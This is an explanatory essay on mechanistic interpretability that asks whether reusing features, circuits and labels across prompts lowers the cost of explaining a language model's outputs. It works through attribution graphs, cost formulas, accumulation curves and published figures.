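# Reuse of features and circuits across prompts, and whether it lowers the cost of explaining a language model

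## What it means to explain a model's answer to one prompt

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by describing what its parts do. Researchers studying a language model often start with one prompt and one predicted word, and trace which parts of the model produced that word. They hope to find a circuit, which is a subset of the model's units, with their connections, that is causally responsible for the behaviour. One widely used way of drawing a circuit for a single prompt is the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

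An attribution graph covers one prompt, but a language model can receive an unlimited number of prompts. How much these graphs help explain the model therefore depends on whether the same features and circuits recur across prompts. If they do, work on one explanation saves work on the next.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. At each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. The layers add to the residual stream using attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and each head has an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much it takes from each position. MLP blocks work within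 a single position, using thousands of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token.

A model's attention heads and MLP blocks are hard to use for explaining an answer because each one does many unrelated jobs across different texts. Even a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts.

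Researchers get around this by training a second network to re-describe the first in terms of features, learned units that are active for a recognisable kind of input or output. The full set of features is a dictionary, and it is sparse, meaning that only a few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary by learning to reconstruct the model's activations at one point in the network. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, a contrast that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also draws. Researchers can therefore replace the block with a transcoder and trace the computation through it, whereas an autoencoder only describes what was present at one point.

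Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature takes a weighted sum of the residual stream at one layer and stays at zero unless the sum passes a threshold. An active feature helps reconstruct the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The training objective penalises both reconstruction error and having many features active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest CLT had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

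A cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can act across layers, gives shorter explanations than transcoders trained separately for each layer. On a prompt asking for the Danish counterpart of "Zagreb:Croatia", the per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, each activating the next. The CLT collapsed these into features at the first layer. But in the per-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other through successive layers, and if the model itself works this way, the CLT's explanation omits that interaction.

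### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku answers "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training data, and we cannot tell which from the output alone.

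To build the graph, the researchers run the prompt through the original model and record its activations. They then replace the MLP blocks with the CLT, which gives a "replacement model" made of more readable parts. Without correction, the replacement model diverges from the original because small errors compound from layer to layer. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement built with the best CLT matched the original's top prediction on only half of a varied set of prompts that excluded easy cases.

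Researchers therefore adapt the replacement model to the specific prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block, at the values recorded on that prompt. They also add error nodes, each of which is the difference, at one layer and position, between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version of it. With those differences added back, every activation and logit matches the original exactly. But nobody can interpret an error node, and it has no incoming connections, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

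Attention patterns and normalisation both depend nonlinearly on the activations, which makes it hard to say how much any one feature contributed to another. Freezing both makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. The effect of a source feature on a target feature is a × w, where a is the source's activation on this prompt and w is the combined strength of the direct routes between the two, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. For example, using invented numbers, if a Dallas feature has activation 4 and its w to a Texas feature is 0.5, the connection has strength 2. The sum of all such incoming connections is exactly the Texas feature's input before its threshold applies.

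Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers then prune them. They take the absolute value of each connection and rescale the connections so that those entering any node sum to one. If A is the resulting table of connection strengths, then A + A² + A³ + … adds up the paths of one step, two steps, three steps and so on. They use this sum to calculate each node's total influence on the output, and drop the nodes with little influence. With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. For one prompt about an acronym, default pruning left 55 nodes, and a more lenient threshold left 236.

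A person then reads the remaining graph, labels its features, and groups related ones into supernodes, which can take hours. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" promote a "say a capital" group, and this group and the Texas group both promote "say Austin". The graph contains both the two-step route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a shortcut that skips Texas.

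The grouping depends on the prompt as well as on the features. One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas. Its legal aspect is irrelevant when the question is about Dallas, so the feature goes into the Texas supernode with the others, but that aspect might matter most on a prompt about Texan courts. A feature can therefore keep the same meaning across prompts and still play a different role.

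The graph describes the replacement model, so it offers only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model produced words that were not capitals. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, took the California features from the resulting graph, and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. The model then answered "Sacramento".

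The swap is hard to explain unless an intermediate "state" step affects the answer. It is stronger evidence than the effects on other features, because some of those follow automatically from how the team intervened. Other groups have since found the same route elsewhere. A 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describes it in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, again alongside shortcuts.

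### Ablation, faithfulness and a standard task

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers remove a unit's contribution and see what changes. They usually do this by setting the unit's activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger form of this test, setting features' activations to negative multiples of their original values.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a proposed circuit accounts for what the model does. Studies of whole tasks commonly measure it by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking how much of the model's performance remains. Ameisen and colleagues also use a stricter measure, mechanistic faithfulness, which compares how the replacement model and the original respond to the same disturbance. This can reveal when the two models reach the same answer by different mechanisms. One layer after a disturbance,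 their responses pointed in much the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the gap widened considerably over later layers, so a single link in a graph is better supported than a long chain of links.

Much of the evidence on reuse comes from work on attention heads and MLP blocks, which often uses indirect object identification (IOI) as a test case. The model is given a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to" and should continue with "Anna", the name that has occurred only once. The task is convenient because researchers can change the names and setting to produce thousands of prompts that seem to require the same computation. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traces parts of the IOI circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and describes redundant paths in it. Redundancy complicates ablation because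 removing one path may change the output very little if a second path carries the same information, even when the first path was contributing to the output.

### How often a graph is informative

The Dallas prompt is a success, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate dates from March 2025 and concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is also rough, since the team chose the prompts and judged for itself what counted as satisfying, and it warned that the rate was difficult to quantify. The team also says that even the successful diagrams capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

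Some of the failures have a known cause. When a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph shows that information about "B" came from the place where "B" stood in the question, but it can't explain why the model attended to that option and not the others, because it treats attention patterns as fixed. In another failure, a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace where the refusal came from. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. On the multiple-choice prompt, they found that the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features, and that moving those features to another option changes the model's choice. Their evidence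 is a set of case studies, so it does not show how much the extension raises the overall success rate.

Newer figures measure other things. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group features into supernodes on Gemma-2-2B. They tested it on 100 questions of the Dallas type, half about US states and half about countries, and it found the intermediate place in 97, but this task was already known to suit the method. They also annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia snippets, had another language model pick the ten most promising, and judged two of those interesting. In one, river-related features were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. Two in a thousand is not a success rate either, because the filter selected for surprises and nobody checked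 whether the other graphs were sound.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study cases closer to ordinary use, with a different kind of graph that uses no transcoder. They take the difference in score between a wrong token and a right one, and trace it back through the layers to see which words and internal states account for it. On failures from tests of instruction-following, coding and agentic work, a map of the influential input words was enough to reveal a pattern in most cases. On mathematics, a substantial share of failures stayed unexplained even with the graph. The team kept only failures where replacing a single token put the model back on a correct path, which were between 17% and 41% of the total, depending on the test.

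None of this gives much reason to revise the one-quarter estimate up or down. The estimate sets a limit on how much reuse can help, because old graphs can reduce the work only for explanations that the method is able to give.

### Cheaper explanations and a global account

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced public software for making attribution graphs, and within months users had generated more than 7,000 of them on Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the software. Each graph is valid for its own prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces", as opposed to general algorithms. For example, a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

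It is tempting to expect that enough traces will amount to an understanding of the model. That expectation runs together two claims.

One is about cost. The more graphs researchers have read, the less the next one should take, because they will already have labels for many of its features and will recognise some of its mechanisms. The Oakland graph is a small example. It has the same layout as the Dallas graph, with Oakland, California and "say Sacramento" in the places of Dallas, Texas and "say Austin", and anyone who has understood one can read the other quickly. (The match is between supernodes. Whether the individual features inside them are the same is a separate matter.)

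The other claim is that the accumulated graphs converge on a global account, meaning a description of the model's computation that holds even for prompts nobody has traced.

Explaining each new prompt can take less work without any such convergence. Suppose a typical pruned graph has 100 features, and after a while 90 of them are always familiar. The labelling work per graph has dropped by nine tenths, but each graph still brings 10 new features, so 1,000 more graphs add 10,000 more and the catalogue keeps growing. An accumulation curve plots the number of distinct units seen so far against the number of prompts analysed. The curve only has to become less steep for new explanations to take less work, but a global account requires it to flatten out across the full range of text the model handles. A curve drawn only from questions about state capitals would flatten early whatever the rest of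 the model was like.

Even a complete catalogue would only list the parts. To predict what the model does on a new prompt, we would also need to know how the parts interact when attention moves different information between token positions, and what the error nodes contain.

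## How the cost divides into one-off and recurring parts

Suppose a team has explained N prompts on the same model. Its average cost per prompt is

F/N + c × U(N)/N + r

F is the fixed cost, incurred once per model, mostly for training the dictionary but also for caching activations, which means running a large body of text through the model and storing which features were active where. U(N) is the accumulation curve, the number of distinct units the team has met after N prompts. A unit can be a feature, a supernode or an attention head, depending on the level at which the team works. The cost of understanding one new unit is c, so c × U(N) is the total for all the units met so far. The work that a prompt needs even if all its units are familiar is r, which covers computing the graph, reading it, and testing the reading on the original model.

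Amortization spreads a one-off cost over many uses, so the average cost per use falls. The fixed cost per prompt, F/N, falls with every extra prompt, whether or not the prompts have anything in common. The cost of new units per prompt falls only if units recur. If every prompt used 100 units that no other prompt used, U(N) would be 100N and the cost of new units would stay at 100c per prompt. The recurring cost per prompt, r, stays constant, so the average total cost per prompt can never drop below r.

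### How quickly new units run out

Let pᵢ be the chance that a randomly chosen prompt uses unit i. The chance that N independently chosen prompts all miss the unit is (1 − pᵢ)^N, so the chance that it has turned up at least once is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N. Adding this up over all units gives the number the team should expect to have seen:

U(N) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

A unit used in one prompt in ten is almost certain to appear within the first 100 prompts, while a unit used in one prompt in 10,000 has only a 1% chance. The curve therefore rises steeply at first, as the common units appear, and its later slope depends on how many rare units there are.

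The formula holds even when units occur together, as the Dallas and Texas features do, because expected counts add up even if the units are not independent. But it assumes that the prompts always come from the same mix. A team that moves from trivia questions to computer code will encounter new units at a higher rate again.

The expected number of new units on prompt N + 1 is Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N. Under these assumptions, this number can only shrink as N grows, but how fast it shrinks remains open.

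Linguists have studied the same problem for words. As a text gets longer, the number of distinct words keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Under Heaps' law, as given in *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024), the number of distinct words is proportional to a power of the text's length, with an exponent between 0 and 1. In the notation used here, this is U(N) = kN^β.

Heaps' law follows from how unevenly people use words. The generalised form of Zipf's law says that the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. *A Simple Derivation of the Heap's Law from the Generalized Zipf's Law* (Boytsov, 2017) derives Heaps' law from this, assuming that words are drawn independently. Applied to units, the argument is that after N prompts the team has probably met most units with a frequency above 1/N. If frequencies fall as 1/i^α, the number of such units grows in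 proportion to N^(1/α). The rarer units met by chance add a number proportional to the same quantity. So β = 1/α, provided α is greater than 1. *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (2010) gives the same relation, and mentions that chemists found both laws in the structural features of small organic molecules.

Whether a model's features behave like this depends on how unevenly the model uses them, which researchers have to measure, and the exponent matters a great deal.

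Suppose every pruned graph has 100 units and k = 100, so the first prompt adds 100 new units. After 10,000 prompts, the graphs contain a million units in total, counting repeats.

If β = 0.5, then 10,000 prompts use U(N) = 100 × 10,000^0.5 = 10,000 distinct units, an average of 1 new unit per prompt. If β = 0.9, the total is about 398,000, an average of 40 per prompt. Early prompts add more new units than later ones, so the rate at the 10,000th prompt is lower than the average. It equals the average multiplied by β, which is about one new unit every two prompts for β = 0.5 and 36 per prompt for β = 0.9.

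If β = 0.5, a unit ten times further down the frequency ranking is 100 times rarer. If β = 0.9, it is only about 13 times rarer. This modest difference in skew makes the catalogue forty times as long for β = 0.9.

A team doesn't need to know β, or how many units exist, to find out where it stands. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next unit is new at

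(units seen exactly once) / (all unit occurrences so far)

This works because the expected number of units seen exactly once in N prompts is Σᵢ Npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Dividing this by N gives, almost exactly, the expected number of new units on the next prompt, and dividing again by the 100 units in a prompt gives the chance that any one of them is new. With β = 0.5, about 5,000 of the 10,000 units in the catalogue will have appeared only once, so the chance is 5,000 out of a million, or 0.5%. With β = 0.9, about 358,000 units will have appeared only once, so the chance is 36%. Like the curve, the estimate holds only for more prompts of the same kind.

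The number of distinct features can't follow a power law forever, because a dictionary has a fixed number of them. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) applied a public CLT dictionary with about 2.5 million features to Gemma-2-2B. The example would use them all after about 77,000 prompts at β = 0.9, or 625 million at β = 0.5. Real curves would start to flatten well before that point, as they do for words in very long texts. But we learn little about the model from a curve that flattens because the dictionary has run out of features, since whatever the dictionary failed to capture remains in the error nodes.

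### Measured figures for each cost

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the fixed cost for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, training a CLT with 2 million features on 1 billion tokens would take roughly 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter model, training a CLT with 5 million features on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 hours, eighteen times as long. Each figure covers a single training run and excludes failed runs and staff time.

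The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku must have cost far more. It had 15 times as many features as the smaller Gemma dictionary, and the team trained it on about 16 times as many tokens. Training compute grows with the product of the two, which would mean around 50,000 H100-hours even if Haiku were no wider or deeper than the small Gemma model. (This is a rough extrapolation, and Anthropic may have used more or less.)

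Many teams can lower F by downloading a public dictionary that someone else has already trained. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that one can build graphs from raw MLP neurons without training a dictionary. But neurons are harder to interpret, so higher c and r would probably offset the saving on F.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for caching and for c. It presents software that describes transcoder features automatically. For each feature, the software samples 100 examples, traces which parts of the input activated the feature in each, and clusters the examples by those causes. Running 24 million tokens through Gemma-2-2B and storing the activations took about 5 GPU-hours on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, and all later analyses could reuse the stored activations. Each batch of 1,000 features then took about 8 GPU-hours, or about 29 seconds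 per feature, excluding the fee for the language model that writes the description.

The value of c also depends on how much one wants to know about a unit. Golimblevskaia and colleagues can optionally check which of the model's next words a feature influences. This adds about 4 GPU-hours per 1,000 features for 5 new tokens. For 15 tokens it adds about 12 GPU-hours, which raises the total to 72 seconds per feature.

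Describing all 2.5 million features in the public Gemma dictionary at 29 seconds each would take about 20,000 GPU-hours, nearly a hundred times the estimate for training a dictionary of similar size. Describing only those that appear in 10,000 prompts would take 80 GPU-hours if β = 0.5, and about 3,200 if β = 0.9. So with a method this thorough, describing features as they appear takes much less compute than describing the whole dictionary in advance.

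The figures for r are the weakest. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts human effort at "a few hours" per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. Birardi and Paulo give about two hours for an experienced reader, but they took this from a video panel of circuit-tracing researchers and did not time anyone.

Neither source separates the time spent working out unfamiliar features from the time spent following paths through the graph. If half of the two hours goes on unfamiliar features, that half belongs under c, and reuse could reduce the time per prompt to as little as one hour. Two hours is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of r for short prompts.

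For long prompts, r would be higher. To build a graph, the software makes a backward pass through the model for each node whose inputs it traces, so the computing time grows in proportion to the number of active features. With about 235 active features per token, as in Haiku, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 and a 2,000-token prompt has about 470,000. Ameisen and colleagues limit the computing time by starting from the output and tracing only the most influential features. Even so, a pruned graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and a person has to find the mechanism among them.

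### Adding the reading time

The table below applies the formula with F = 215 GPU-hours (training plus caching), c = 29 seconds, r = two hours, and U(N) from the example with 100 units per prompt. All entries are average minutes per prompt.

| Prompts explained | Fixed cost | New units, β = 0.5 | New units, β = 0.9 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,900 | 48 | 48 | 120 |
| 100 | 129 | 5 | 30 | 120 |
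| 1,000 | 13 | 1.5 | 24 | 120 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 19 | 120 |

The table's inputs come from different dictionaries and GPUs, so only the rough proportions are meaningful. The table also counts an hour of GPU time as equal to an hour of a researcher's time, which almost certainly overstates the cost of GPU time.

Over the first few hundred prompts, the total time per prompt falls mainly because the fixed cost per prompt falls. After that, the total changes little. Going from 1,000 prompts to 10,000 lowers it from 134 minutes to 122 if β = 0.5, and from 157 to 140 if β = 0.9. At 10,000 prompts, there are about forty times as many new units with β = 0.9 as with β = 0.5, but the total is only 15% higher. With β = 0.5, further reuse could save at most another two minutes per prompt.

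This would change if software did the reading. Birardi and Paulo's program turns a prompt into a graph with grouped features in 14 to 24 minutes on a single small GPU, not counting the interventions that test the groups. If r were 20 minutes, the total per prompt after 10,000 prompts would be about 22 minutes for β = 0.5 and 40 for β = 0.9. With β = 0.9, new units would account for almost half of that time. The shape of the accumulation curve therefore matters more as reading takes less time.

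Explaining a whole task at once, rather than one prompt at a time, can also avoid most of r. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) run a model once over many examples of a task and store the activations. They then use sparse linear regression to find which units predict which later ones. This gives one circuit for the whole task and requires no backward passes. On a benchmark with known circuits, the method was about as accurate as methods based on interventions and used much less compute.

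That test used the model's own components, though. For features, Yin and colleagues offer a qualitative case study, and the computation needed for the regression between two layers grows with the square of the dictionary size. The method also finds statistical dependence, which is weaker evidence of a mechanism than an intervention. Most importantly, a circuit for a task describes what usually happens on that task, so explaining a particular odd answer still requires a graph of that prompt. Yin and colleagues call their method complementary to such graphs.

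### When a new model replaces the old one

A dictionary and its feature labels are specific to one model. When developers replace the model, a team explaining the new one has to repeat the one-off work counted in F and start a new accumulation curve. So N in the formula is the number of prompts the team explains before the model is replaced.

A model's time in service can be short. Anthropic published its graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025 and, according to its *Model deprecations*, retired the model less than eleven months later, on 19 February 2026. Researchers may well keep learning from a retired model, but explanations of its answers no longer describe a system that customers use.

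When a model is replaced early, time per prompt rises mainly because the fixed work is spread over fewer prompts. In the example above, a team that explains only 1,000 prompts before the model changes, instead of 10,000, spends 13 minutes of fixed work per prompt instead of 1.3. The average number of new units per prompt also rises, from 1 to 3.2 when β = 0.5, which adds about one minute per prompt, and from 40 to 50 when β = 0.9, which adds about five.

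Some of this loss might be avoidable if circuits carry over from one model to another. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to use a smaller model to predict which attention heads and MLP blocks matter in a larger one. For a given task, they scored each component of the small model by importance, then used a learned table of weights to convert those scores into scores for the large model.

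Training the table involves running the large model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted version, in which the information that the task depends on has changed. Components with high predicted scores keep their activations from the normal prompt, and the other components' activations move towards those from the corrupted one. Training adjusts the table so that the large model still gives its normal output while as few components as possible keep their normal activations. The same table then works for other tasks, so training it is a one-off cost that many uses can share.

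For a range of circuit sizes, Shao and colleagues kept only the top-scoring components and averaged how much of the model's performance remained. An untrained table scores about 0.25 on this measure. They compared the predicted circuits with circuits found directly in the large model. On multiple-choice questions, in the transfer from the 1-billion to the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the predicted circuit scored 0.48 and the direct one 0.47, a recovery of 103%. Recovery was 45% to 50% for transfers to the 8-billion version, and 28% to 33% for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models.

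These percentages are inflated because they include the 0.25 that an untrained table already achieves. Subtracting it lowers recovery to between 27% and 34% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and to between 6% and 14% on Qwen-2.5. The predicted circuits did well on the 3-billion-parameter model, but they had little to match there, because direct search averaged only 0.38 over six tasks and barely beat the untrained table on three of them. Still, the predictions were not just luck, since performance fell on all six tasks when Shao and colleagues scrambled the small model's scores before converting them.

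Even if the locations of a circuit's components transferred perfectly to a new model, a team would save only the machine time needed to find them among several hundred heads and blocks. It would still need a dictionary and labels, and someone would still have to work out what the components do. Moving features between models is a separate problem. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) approaches it by learning a map from one model's activations to another's. A team that used this method would have to check that each feature still meant the same thing before reusing its label.

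Knowledge of the algorithms seems to carry over best when the model changes. Shao and colleagues cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found similar algorithms in models of different sizes and at different stages of training, although the components that carried them out varied. They also cite Prakash and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) tends to strengthen a model's existing mechanisms rather than replace them. The two-step route from Dallas through Texas to Austin fits this pattern, since researchers found it in both Haiku and Gemma-2-2B. Anyone who knows about that route will think to look for it in the next model, but will need a new dictionary with at least some labelled features to check whether it is there.

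## Labelling a feature once and reusing the label

A label is a short description of a feature, such as "names of US states". It is the easiest part of an explanation to reuse, because anyone who finds the feature in another graph of the same model can look up its label.

### How software writes and scores a label

Software writes most labels, using a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023 for single neurons. As Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe it, the software collects the passages on which a unit is most active and asks a second language model, the explainer, what they have in common. In two examples from *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" concerns mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" concerns misspellings.

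Labelling features has become much cheaper. The research group EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. The estimated cost per feature fell from about 13 cents to less than one cent.

The passages that activate a feature do not always reveal what it does. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature that is active on the word "on" and on certain verbs, but whose main effect is to make the model write "the basis of" or "based on". An explainer given only these passages would miss that effect. Neuronpedia, which stores feature labels as well as attribution graphs, addresses this problem with a labelling method called *np_max-act-logits*. The method gives the explainer the text around the feature's strongest activation and the ten output tokens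 the feature promotes most. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reports that this method is better at identifying "say X" features, which are common in the late layers of attribution graphs.

Researchers have no correct labels to compare against, so they score a label by testing predictions based on it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced several such tests that take little compute. In the detection test, a language model reads the label and a mixture of passages, then picks out the passages on which the feature should be active. In the fuzzing test, it judges whether the tokens highlighted in a passage are the ones on which the feature is active.

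*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a different set of scores. Clarity measures whether the feature activates on passages that a language model writes to fit the label. Responsiveness measures whether it activates on real passages that fit the label. Purity measures whether it activates mainly on passages that fit the label or also on unrelated ones.

A label can do well on one test and badly on another. Suppose a feature is active on the name of any US state. The label "Texas" would score well on clarity, because every passage about Texas activates the feature, but badly on detection, because it misses the other 49 states. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains that overly broad labels have the opposite problem, because they lead the model to write passages that don't activate the feature.

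### The cost of labelling 2,000 prompts

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, calculate how much a team saves by labelling only the features that matter and by storing the labels. They use public CLT dictionaries for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and for Gemma-2-2B. (The Gemma dictionary is a smaller one than the 2.5-million-feature dictionary that Birardi and Paulo used.)

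Their method starts by ranking the features that are active on a prompt. It compares the prompt with a corrupted version and gives feature f at token position t the score

S(f, t) = Σₛ Δa × (Wₛ · gₛ)

Here Δa is the difference in the feature's activation between the two versions, Wₛ is what the feature writes to the residual stream at point s, and gₛ is the gradient, which estimates how much a small change at that point would affect the answer. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas ablating the features one at a time would take more than 4,000 forward passes.

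The method keeps the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, up to a fixed limit per prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then writes a label for each feature from 40 passages, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini scores the label. Labelling and scoring a feature takes about 31,000 tokens, 86% of them for scoring, and costs about $0.0235.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Active feature occurrences on an average prompt | 4,188 | 5,190 |
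| Cost of labelling all of them | $98.42 | $121.97 |
| Cost of labelling the top 100 | $2.35 | $2.35 |
| Distinct features kept over 2,000 prompts | about 4,400 | about 4,000 |
| Cost of labelling those | $103.40 | $94.00 |
| Features in the whole dictionary | 524,288 | 425,984 |
| Cost of labelling the whole dictionary | $12,320.77 | $10,010.62 |

An occurrence is one feature at one token position. A feature active on five tokens counts as five occurrences but needs only one label, so the per-prompt costs in the table are upper limits.

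Labelling only the features that the prompts used was 119 times cheaper for Llama, and 106 times for Gemma, than labelling the whole dictionary. These ratios are weak evidence about how much features are reused, because they depend on the size of the dictionary. Adding another half a million features that the prompts never used to the Llama dictionary would have roughly doubled its ratio.

A better comparison is with a team that labels the top 100 features again for every prompt. The team would write 200,000 labels, which would cost $4,700. Storing the labels cuts that cost about 45-fold for Llama, to roughly 5 cents per prompt, and 50-fold for Gemma.

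For Llama, the accumulation curve rises from U(1) = 100 to U(2,000) = 4,400. If it follows the power law U(N) = kN^β, then β = ln 44 / ln 2,000, or about 0.50. The same calculation for Gemma gives 0.49. These results would change somewhat if features repeated within a prompt. For example, if the top 100 occurrences in a prompt contained only 70 distinct features on average, the saving for Llama would be 32-fold and β would be 0.54.

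Two points can't show that the curve is a power law, though. Suppose the task draws on a fixed pool of 4,400 features, and each prompt uses 100 of them at random. There would still be 100 distinct features after one prompt and 4,400 after 2,000. But 99% of the pool would have appeared after only 200 prompts, when the power law predicts about 1,400 distinct features. After 20,000 prompts, the power law predicts about 13,800, while the pool still gives 4,400. A count at 200 prompts would be enough to distinguish the two.

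Even without reuse, labelling the top 100 features costs $2.35 per prompt, which is little compared with reading the graph, which can take a person up to two hours. The ranking step must also be repeated for every prompt, and stored labels don't shorten it. Ranking took about 24 hours for 2,000 prompts on a single Nvidia A40 GPU, or 43 seconds each.

Reuse saves far more time when people write the labels. At one minute per label, 200,000 labels would take over 3,300 hours to write, and 4,400 would take about 73 hours.

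### Repetitive prompts and a small budget

The figures in the cost calculation almost certainly come from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Chen and colleagues do not name the task there, but they describe a set of 2,000 templated IOI prompts.

Prompts like these show more reuse than ordinary prompts would. For example, one Llama feature is active on the "and" between two names, as in "Arthur and Ruby had a long argument", and it can recur in many prompts because the templates keep producing that construction. Other features depend on the particular name, such as one for "Jacob", but the templates draw names from a list, so few such features remain to be found once every name has appeared. This makes the fixed pool at least as plausible as the power law for IOI. Two thousand prompts from real users would have much less in common, and there is no reason to expect that 4,400 labels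 would be enough for them.

The budget of 100 also leaves out most of the computation. To measure faithfulness on IOI, Chen and colleagues take the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names, and calculate

(L(circuit) − L(corrupted)) / (L(full model) − L(corrupted))

A score of 0 means the selected features do no better than the corrupted prompt, and a score of 1 means they recover the full model's preference for the right name. With the top 100 features, the average was about 0.35 for Llama and 0.40 for Gemma, and the standard deviation of the Gemma scores across prompts was larger than their mean. With 800 features per prompt, the averages rose to 0.76 for Llama and 0.90 for Gemma.

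Labelling features that account for roughly a third of the behaviour on Llama costs $103.40. Labelling 800 features per prompt would cost up to $18.80 without reuse. The saving from reuse would depend on how many of the additional features recur. Chen and colleagues say the number of distinct features grows so steeply with the budget that they considered scoring the labels too expensive for budgets above 100.

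Testing some features in pairs slightly improves the selection when only a small number can be kept. If two features together restore more of the behaviour than their separate effects combined, ranking them separately undervalues them. A Llama feature for tokens beginning with "J" fell just below the cutoff in the simpler ranking, but it strengthened the effect of a later feature for given names, so the revised ranking kept it. With the revised ranking, 50 features per prompt reproduced the model's output about as well as 75 chosen by the simpler one.

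Chen and colleagues count this as a one-third reduction in the number of labels needed, which is right for a single prompt. For a team that stores its labels, the reduction depends on how many features drop out of every prompt, since a feature that remains in even one prompt still needs a label.

### Whether a stored label fits a new prompt

Chen and colleagues scored their labels on Wikipedia sentences. The table gives the results for features chosen with the pairwise correction. The docstring task is to complete the documentation of a Python function.

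| Features scored | Clarity | Purity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, top 50, Llama | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| IOI, top 50, Gemma | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Docstring, top 50, Llama | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Docstring, top 50, Gemma | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Docstring, top 100, Llama | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Docstring, top 100, Gemma | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

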